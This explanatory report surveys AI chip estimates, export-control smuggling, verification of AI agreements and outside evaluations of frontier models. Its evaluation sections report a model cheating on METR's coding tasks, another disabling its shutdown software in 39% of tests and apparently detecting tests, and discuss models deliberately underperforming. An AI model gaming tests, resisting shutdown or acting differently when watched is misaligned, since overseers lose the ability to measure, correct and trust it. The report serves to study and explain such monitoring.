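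Google designs its own TPU chips and buys them from the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 financial year, and its executives have said that custom AI chips account for roughly 65–70% of such revenue, or about $8 to $8.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates Google's share of this and divides it by an estimated price per chip, based on component costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It puts Broadcom's TPU shipments for the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65% in a quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the newer chips are more powerful.

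Amazon mostly uses its Trainium chips itself or rents them out, so there are no sales figures from which to estimate their number. You and colleagues start instead with two data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi, which they expected to hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew by 150% in the quarter after these data centres began operating, which suggests the two sites held more than half of the rental fleet. From this and other evidence, You and colleagues put the total at 2 to 3 million.

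This is a sensible way to estimate Amazon's total, but it makes the coverage figure partly circular. The estimate of chips sold is based partly on chips that Epoch AI has already located, so a large Amazon site that nobody knew about could be missing from both the estimated total and the count of located chips. Supply-chain data provides a more independent check. The bank Morgan Stanley used Amazon's share of packaging capacity at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to predict that 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be produced in 2025. You and colleagues now think this prediction was too low, but it makes a total several times larger than their estimate unlikely.

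For Huawei, they rely on other analysts, who disagree. SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would produce 653,000 of its most advanced chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2025, while the research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 and Bloomberg reported about 300,000. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 for all Ascend chips, but it may have counted only chips made entirely within China, and Huawei had also used parts from TSMC.

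You et al. mostly follow SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and estimate 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein's figures for Huawei's two main chip models would give about 390,000 at the same conversion rates.

### Chips diverted past export controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions. Smuggling causes analysts to assign chips to the wrong owner and often the wrong country. It doesn't change the total number of chips sold, because the manufacturer has already counted the sale.

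Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000. The rest of the median depends on how much smuggling Epoch AI assumes goes undetected. For readers who want only documented cases, the figure of nearly 300,000 is more suitable.

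The think tank CNAS (2025) attributes part of the uncertainty to a lack of resources at the US agency that enforces the controls. The agency's enforcement budget has fallen in real terms, although it gained many more responsibilities in 2022. CNAS's estimate for 2024, as summarised by the reference site Longterm Wiki, was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips. This is lower than Epoch AI's estimate partly because it covers a single year and counts chips rather than H100 equivalents. One of Nvidia's newer chips is equivalent to more than two H100s.

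Other estimates are in dollars. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the Financial Times used sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge to trace $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips over three months. To compare this with Epoch AI's figure, an analyst would need to know the black-market price and which chips the smugglers sold.

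Customs records can provide evidence of smuggling even when no one has been caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The difference doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries can record the same shipment at different values, in different categories or under different countries of origin. But a gap this large is a good reason to investigate that route.

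Estimates of China's total computing power also differ in what they include. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk includes foreign computers that Chinese users access over the internet, which may explain much of the difference. Such use doesn't appear in customs records because the chips never enter China.

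### Searching without the other side's consent

A government that suspects a rival of building a secret data centre may not be able to send inspectors. In arms control, the monitoring methods a country can use without the other side's permission are called national technical means. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that US treaties with the Soviet Union and later Russia, from SALT I to New START, explicitly allowed these methods and forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring.

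Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, apply the idea to AI, assuming that the other side is trying to hide unauthorised data centres or training runs. They discuss remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.

They are most hopeful about infrared images, because the heat from AI chips is hard to hide. However, heat shows only that a building uses energy, and a factory or an ordinary data centre can be hot too.

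A state could also measure another country's electricity use by stealing data from the grid or placing its own sensors. Wasil and colleagues think that a state could reasonably estimate the computing work done at a site from an accurate measurement of the energy reaching it, though rough measurements might reveal only large violations. They compare this with how economists have used energy consumption to question China's reported economic growth. National figures such as these may suggest that something is wrong, but a monitor can't use them to identify which building to investigate.

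Analysts use customs data to look for regions that import many more chips than their declared data centres need. Banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as American banks already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's financial crimes unit. In the early 2010s, one such report helped investigators uncover an international bribery scheme and seize more than $100 million. Trade and bank records could reveal a project before construction begins, but they are less useful against a country that makes its own chips.

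Several of these records might be more informative together. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a short forum post, proposes linking records of procurement, trade, construction permits and energy use in a single network, much as banks do to look for money laundering. Its author describes the idea as very raw, and it is not a tested system.

Intelligence services can also break into computers and recruit people with inside knowledge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, proposes six largely independent "layers" of verification, including national intelligence. Each layer could in principle check every part of an agreement. The paper treats satellite images and open sources only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them.

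Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective intelligence work is. It benefits from the large number of people who work on a leading model. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. A secret project might use fewer people and watch them closely, and automation could reduce the number further. Even so, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work.

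### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate method can produce mostly false alarms when hidden sites are rare. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that could contain an undeclared AI data centre, and 20 of them do. A monitor checks every building with a method that flags 90% of the real sites and wrongly flags 2% of the other buildings. It then checks the flagged buildings with a second, independent method that has the same error rates.

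| Stage | Real sites | Other buildings | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
| Flagged by the first check | 18 | about 200 | about 8% |
| Flagged by both checks | about 16 | about 4 | about 80% |

After the first check, a monitor who publicly accused the owner of a flagged building would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. The second check makes the list short enough to investigate each building, but the shorter list omits about four of the 20 real sites.

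The improvement depends on the two checks producing different errors. An aluminium smelter that triggers a heat sensor will probably also stand out in electricity data, because both measurements respond to its energy use. If half of the first check's false alarms also triggered the second, about 100 ordinary buildings would remain on the list and only 14% of the flags would be right. A better second check might use chip purchases or the purpose listed on the building's permits.

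The result also depends on the number of hidden sites, which the monitor doesn't know. With only two hidden sites, a building flagged by both checks would have a 29% chance of being one. With none, the first check would still flag about 200 buildings.

A search like this could find strong evidence of a violation, but it could not show that a country has declared everything. If each of the 20 sites has an independent 90% chance of being flagged by the first check, the chance that it flags all of them is only about 12%. Requiring both checks to flag every site reduces that chance to 1.5%.

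### Small and dispersed clusters

The invented example assumes a 90% detection rate, which is plausible only for large sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a cluster of 5,000 H100s. The cluster would need about 6 MW, similar to the electricity use of 5,500 American homes. With the chips installed at Abilene, the same computing power would need only about 4 MW. Epoch AI misses many sites below 100 MW even when nobody is hiding them.

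Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each such cluster if it already had the chips. Twenty of them would contain 100,000 chips, and the state could connect them for distributed training, in which computers at separate sites train one model together. This is less efficient than using a single site, but Scher and Thiergart think a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford to pay, say, 30% more. They expect searches for data centres to be useful mainly if the sites of concern have more than about 50,000 chips.

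Wasil and colleagues also say that their methods would struggle if a state spread its computing power over several smaller sites. They disagree with Scher and Thiergart mainly about electricity. Wasil and colleagues hope that more precise energy monitoring could catch smaller violations, whereas Scher and Thiergart argue that a 6 MW site uses too little power to stand out. Scher and Thiergart have the stronger case, and it is likely to get stronger as chips become more efficient. By their figures, chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before, so after three years the same work would need about a quarter of the power.

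Spreading chips over many sites gives a monitor more chances to find a site. If each of 20 small sites had a 5% chance of being flagged, the chance of flagging at least one would be 64%. But at the false-alarm rate in the invented example, the monitor would also flag about 200 ordinary buildings.

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than looking for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and most data centres don't contain any of these chips. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture until destruction. Both systems would need the cooperation of chip makers and the countries being monitored, and would have to deal with the millions of chips already sold. Epoch AI's public accounts can't replace these systems, since a single error in them was as large as ten clusters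 of 100,000 H100s.

Baker and colleagues are more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart about what a full system could achieve. They argue whistleblowers, interviews and chip tracking could work even when clusters are relatively small, because people still have to buy, install and operate the chips. They also warn that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. A state that cannot hide a data centre might instead run forbidden work at a declared one, so monitors would have to check how known chips are used as well as search for unknown ones.

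All these papers recommend combining several methods, and none expects satellites alone to be enough. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the papers are not fully independent. Scher wrote one and co-wrote another, Wasil and colleagues thank Baker for suggestions, and Baker and colleagues thank Scher and Thiergart for help. The papers also rely on historical precedents and estimates of chips and power rather than on trial searches for hidden sites. Two of them, by Wasil and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues, call for exercises in which one team tries to defeat the checks, which would be a better test.

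### Research on a handful of chips

Research into better training methods, which an agreement might also restrict, would be even harder to monitor. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of them were developed with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do that much work in less than two days and would use about 10 kilowatts. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

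Better training methods also make small clusters more dangerous over time. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that training becomes about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. If an agreement set a fixed limit on cluster size, developers could gradually train more capable models without exceeding it.

Researchers do eventually need larger clusters, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the training code on large, declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. A group that made a discovery on a few hidden chips would then risk exposure when it tried to use it in a large model. This would not stop a state that also had a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult problem. He expects whistleblowers and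 intelligence work to be most effective against covert projects.

At present, much AI research requires experts as well as chips. Scher estimates very roughly that there are tens of thousands of these experts, which gives intelligence services a limited group to watch. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, a secret project will need chips but few or no experts.

Scher also suggests looking for the results of forbidden research. If a developer's models improved more than its declared chips and methods could explain, inspectors would have a reason to investigate. It is hard to predict how much a model should improve, so an unexpected gain would not prove a violation. Inspectors would also have to test the model, which they could not do if the whole project were secret.

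## Testing models from outside the company

A data centre's capacity limits what a developer can train there, but finding out what a finished model can do requires giving it tasks and marking the results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026. It was then the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones, and published enough about its method for outsiders to see which choices produced that estimate.

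Every evaluation of this sort goes through much the same steps:

| Step | Main choice | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the claim | The model's limit, or what a customer can get from it | Reporting one as the other |
| Obtain the model | Weights, public API or access before release | Testing a different version from the one people use |
| Choose the tasks | Public or private | Leaked answers, or tasks nobody else can inspect |
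| Set the harness and budget | The same for every model, or the best for each | Blaming the model for a weak set-up |
| Run the tests | How many attempts | Mistaking luck or a technical fault for ability |
| Score them | How to treat cheating and how to combine results | Letting one scoring rule decide the outcome |
| State the uncertainty | Which sources of error to include | A narrow range that ignores the choice of tasks |

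### Which claim, and which version of the model

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old at the time. CAISI compared this claim with its own measurements of the models' capabilities.

To find a model's limits, testers may need a version that customers cannot buy. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese model with leading American ones, which CAISI tested with their system-level safeguards switched off because refusals would have lowered their scores. That is the right choice for comparing ability, but it may exaggerate how much more help a hacker could get from the American products, since the public versions have the safeguards on.

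Testers who run an open-weight model themselves control the set-up, but they can also configure it badly. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check the installation, it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The check was sensible, but a matching score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that V4 Pro was also working properly as an agent, using tools over many steps. Two of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro fell furthest behind were agent tasks.

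Testers can also use the public API. In October 2026 the Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 safety tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through the API, without money or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Testers who don't depend on the company can publish freely, but they have less control over what the company is running behind the API.

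Outside testers need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its unedited reasoning text, but METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing. Testers may also have little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the non-profit SecureBio had agreed to five business days of testing GPT-6 Astra but got four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

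### Public, private and faulty tasks

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. These are its scores beside those of two American models:

| Field | Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% | 46% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 79% |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 44% | 78% | 60% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% | 72% |
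| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% | 91% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 79% | 63% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% | 94% |

V4 Pro nearly matched the American models in science and mathematics. It was far behind on hacking challenges, on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The gap in software depended heavily on the task. V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 34 behind on the private PortBench.

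Leaked answers could explain some of that difference. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from public code repositories. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had developed the benchmark, reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If correct solutions could never pass those tests, a programmer who hadn't seen the answers would score at most about 84%. CAISI later measured Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 89.6% on a slightly smaller version of the set. Mythos Preview probably passed some of the flawed tests, either because its solutions happened to match what the tests required or because it had seen the answers.

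PortBench may also be harder than SWE-bench Verified, or suit American models better. Outsiders cannot tell, because they cannot read its tasks. They also cannot fully check the other two benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are not public either, and CAISI ran only a sample of the hacking challenges and estimated the full score from it.

Critics have also questioned CAISI's motives. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the office probably has its own political agenda, and notes that an independent index shows a fairly constant gap between American and Chinese models, while CAISI shows a widening one. There are grounds for suspicion. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that "American AI dominates"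 and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

CAISI's best answer is that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also published a finding that didn't suit the Secretary's message. In 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. That result still depended on CAISI's decision to exclude American models that were much weaker or much more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

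The case for private tests is still strong because developers can train on anything public, deliberately or by accident. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which has built a private chemistry benchmark with CAISI, makes this argument in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. (The government recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) Scale has an interest in such tests, but the SWE-bench audit supports his argument.

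Testers can also publish the program that creates the tasks and generate new tasks for each evaluation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli firm A Security did this in November 2026 with web applications containing planted vulnerabilities. No model could have seen these applications before, and anyone can use the generator to make more.

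DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the closed models, found 86%. Each application had 14 vulnerabilities, so the gap is equivalent to finding 13 instead of 12. The five closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test doesn't show how DeepSeek compares with Anthropic's models. DeepSeek's small lead over five selected models on one type of hacking is compatible with CAISI's finding of a large gap overall.

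### The harness and the budget

A model working as an agent needs software, called a harness, to pass it the task, run its commands and return the results. The harness can matter as much as the difference between two generations of models. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation in September 2026, reports two scores for the same model on the foundation's benchmark of interactive environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model.

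Both scores are valid for different purposes. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other companies' models. A monitor who wants to know whether any available system can solve these environments should use 99.9%. That score reflects OpenAI's software as well as its model, so it isn't directly comparable with a rival's score on the standard harness.

The wording of a prompt can affect a model's score. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other testers, which it attributes to differences in prompts, harnesses and budgets.

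For V4 Pro's agent tasks, CAISI used the same simple harness for all models and limited each attempt to 500,000 or 1 million "weighted tokens". Each token the model writes counts in full, each distinct token it reads counts at 23%, and every token it reads, including repeats, counts at another 2%. Repeats add up because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens and read 1 million distinct ones, or 20 million including repeats, would use 930,000 weighted tokens. A shared limit makes the comparison fair, but a model that would succeed with more tokens will look less able than it is.

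### How CAISI got eight months

CAISI combined the results with a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners developed to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students. A model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI knows only which tasks each model solved, so it estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results.

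The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this formula they equal e^(θ − δ), so a gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI reports ability in Elo points, as in chess ratings, and each 200 points triple the odds. More exactly, they multiply them by √10, or 3.16. This is what a model's chances would look like before and after a gain of 200 points:

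| Task | Chance before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 9 | 28.5 | 97% |
| Medium | 50% | 1 | 3.16 | 76% |
| Hard | 10% | 0.11 | 0.35 | 26% |

The probability doesn't triple on any of these tasks, and it can't triple for a model that already succeeds more than a third of the time. Some coverage confuses probability with odds. The Decoder, writing about a later evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3, said that 400 points mean a tenfold rise in the probability of solving a task, but the chart it was describing, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives a tenfold rise in the odds.

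Average scores can understate a gain. In the example, the average chance of success rises from 50% to 66%, which looks like a doubling of the odds, although they tripled on each task. CAISI gave GPT-5.5 1,260 points and V4 Pro 800, which corresponds to 14 times the odds of success on any single task. Calculated from their average scores on the hacking benchmark, 71% and 32%, GPT-5.5's odds would be only about five times V4 Pro's.

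If all models attempt the same tasks, this version of the method ranks them by their weighted total score, regardless of which tasks they solved. The difficulty estimates become useful when models have taken different tests. For example, CAISI could place V4 Pro on a chart of 35 models and 16 benchmarks, even though it reported only nine benchmarks for that model.

The weighting matters more. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, which is a reasonable choice but not the only one. ARC-AGI-2 therefore counted as much as all three mathematics competitions together. With this weighting, the averages in the table come to 71% for Opus 4.6 and 63% for V4 Pro, a gap of 8 points. If all nine benchmarks counted equally, the gap would be 5 points, because V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in all three competitions.

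CAISI converts points into months by plotting each model's score against its release date. V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28, about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If American models gained the 460 points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 in about eight months, they gained nearly 60 points a month, so an error of 28 points would change the estimated lag by only about two weeks. The error range covers chance variation in the results but not the choice of tasks, which had a far larger effect. With the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the lag was two months instead of eight.

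Two months later CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. This is weak evidence that the gap had narrowed, because the benchmarks had changed and no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had one of its worst results. On hacking alone, GLM-5.2 matched a model only four months older. Other estimates of the gap vary, and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in November that it could reach nine months.

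The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar statistical model. Epoch AI estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark, but it uses overall benchmark scores instead of results on individual tasks. It can therefore include scores published by other testers, though these may reflect differences between the testers' harnesses. Epoch AI also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, which CAISI assumes to be the same for all tasks. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the index has consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones.

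### Kimi K3

The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was fast but narrow. The two institutes published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes tested only hacking ability, and they ran a limited set of tests because of the way the model was hosted.

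The first test was ExploitBench, which gives the model 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the average of the top American models as 76.2% but does not name them. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

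CAISI and UK AISI estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from this benchmark alone. They gave its score a wider error range than the scores of other models, which they had also tested on other kinds of hacking. The wider range accounts only for the small number of tasks, not for the possibility that a model is unusually good or bad at attacking browsers.

Small changes in set-up may also affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint report two weeks later. This difference of 2.6 percentage points is small compared with the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models, but it is a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

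The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which takes a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best earlier models had succeeded six and seven times out of ten, so they are probably more reliable, but ten attempts are too few to tell by how much.

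One success is enough to show that a model can do a task. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They tested it on a simulated network with no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that it could attack well-protected companies.

The security firm Irregular was more impressed by Kimi K3 in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on Irregular's benchmark of long attacks. Closed models began solving tasks early in 2026, and Kimi K3 later did too. Irregular suggested that open-weight models may be catching up on some long hacking tasks. Both assessments can be right, because Kimi K3 could be far behind the leading models in July and still solve tasks that no publicly evaluated model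 had solved by the end of 2025.

### When the model cheats

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. The method closely resembles item response theory, with human working time in place of difficulty. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, a ten-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, and the model may be much faster or slower.

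In June 2026 METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Cheating means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. When METR left them out, it lost the data for several of the longest tasks and got 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World.

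These numbers differ so much because the test has few very long tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, there are hardly any failures to help estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. A horizon of 270 hours is then an extrapolation to tasks more than ten times as long as any in the test. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

The 11.3-hour figure is still useful for judging how often the model completes a task by the rules. But a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it, so the figure could understate its ability. Testers need to read records of the model's actions to find out. CAISI has described using AI tools to search such records for cheating.

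Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR updated its tests in November, and the new version has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these depend on human judges, who may disagree, but automatic scoring would leave out such work.

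The writer Ramez Naam made a broader objection in November. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argued that time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. He cited OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, in which the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than in forecasts based on METR's chart. METR's weaker results on open-ended tasks support part of his argument. They show that a horizon for coding is a poor guide to other work, but not that METR measured the coding tasks wrongly.

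### What a low score can mean

A genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt, harness or budget. Elicitation means finding the set-up that gets the best results from a model. If the ARC Prize Foundation had tested Astra only with its standard harness, readers might have concluded that the model could not do more than a third of the benchmark. A tester with four days has less chance to find a better set-up than a developer that has worked with the model for months. Outside scores are therefore often better treated as a lower limit on a model's ability, provided the tester has ruled out leaked answers and cheating.

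Running more attempts won't necessarily reveal a weak set-up, because each attempt repeats the same mistake. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a NIST report, show how statistical models can separate sources of variation in benchmark results and estimate the difficulty of each item. A tester can use these methods to check whether a result depends on a few unusual tasks, but has to try more than one harness to learn how much the harness affects the result.

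A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. This is a particular problem for safety tests, which a model can pass by behaving well only when it detects a test. Fangcun found that, after a warning that shutdown was imminent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model often appeared to detect the tests, so Fangcun cautioned that the figures might not match its behaviour in normal use.

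The same thing could distort a test of ability if a model deliberately did badly. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that testers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that today's models do not game their tasks for long-term goals. If he is right, a surprisingly low score today is more likely to come from weak elicitation. But Mallen also doubts that test results reveal much about how models behave in other settings.

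None of this helps with models that a developer never releases. METR could include such models when it examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model that the company's progress had sped up 1.7-fold. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), because it had added new, unreleased models. The intervals are wide enough that the difference could be chance. But Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models rule out an explanation that the public models alone would have allowed, namely a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress.

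## Watching how AI is used and where it goes wrong

Monitors want to know how much people use AI, and how often it causes harm or does something its users didn't want. They need to know the amount of use to interpret the number of failures, because three hundred failures would be alarming among a thousand uses but barely noticeable among a billion. Both are harder to measure once a model is on sale than in testing. A tester chooses the tasks and counts every attempt, but users choose their own tasks, and no outsider sees all their attempts or all the failures.

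### Measuring use

The companies that host AI models have the most complete records of use and keep most of them private. Outsiders rely mainly on five substitutes:

| Measure | What it counts | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company usage reports | Users, requests or topics at one company | Rivals' customers, and any of its own whom the company leaves out |
| Marketplace traffic | Tokens passing through a service such as OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models | Anyone who buys directly from a developer or cloud company, or runs a model privately |
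| Download counts | Copies of open-weight models fetched from a site such as Hugging Face | Users of closed models, and people who get a copy from someone else |
| Business surveys | Firms that say they use AI | Households, and firms that use AI without knowing it |
| Payment data | Customers or spending visible to one payments company | Free users, people running open-weight models themselves, and firms whose AI costs are part of a larger cloud bill |

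Analysts can't add these figures together because they count different things. One coding agent can use more tokens in an afternoon than hundreds of people chatting, so a jump in marketplace traffic may come from a handful of customers. Download counts can overstate or understate use. An automated test that downloads a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads it once and copies it to a thousand machines adds one.

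Stein and colleagues mention other sources of data on AI use, including SimilarWeb's estimates of website traffic and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI systems. Website visits don't include software that calls a model through an API, and people who agree to share their conversations may not be typical users. Governments could ask for more data. Stein and colleagues suggest that model hosts report their total volume of requests by industry and region, and point out that Britain's statistics office already receives combined data from payments companies. AI companies may resist, since a breakdown by industry would show competitors where to look for customers.

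The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses shows how much a question's wording can matter. In late 2025, about 10% of firms answered yes to its original question, which asked about AI used in producing goods or services. In November 2025, about 18% answered yes to a broader question covering any part of the business, and by July 2026 that share had reached 22%. Adoption as measured by the broader question therefore rose by a little over a fifth in eight months. An analyst who joined the two series would wrongly conclude that it had more than doubled in under a year.

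The 22% also doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI. A bakery whose owner asks a chatbot to write the menu counts as much as a bank with thousands of AI agents. The person who fills in the form may not know what colleagues use, or that the company's customer-service software contains a language model.

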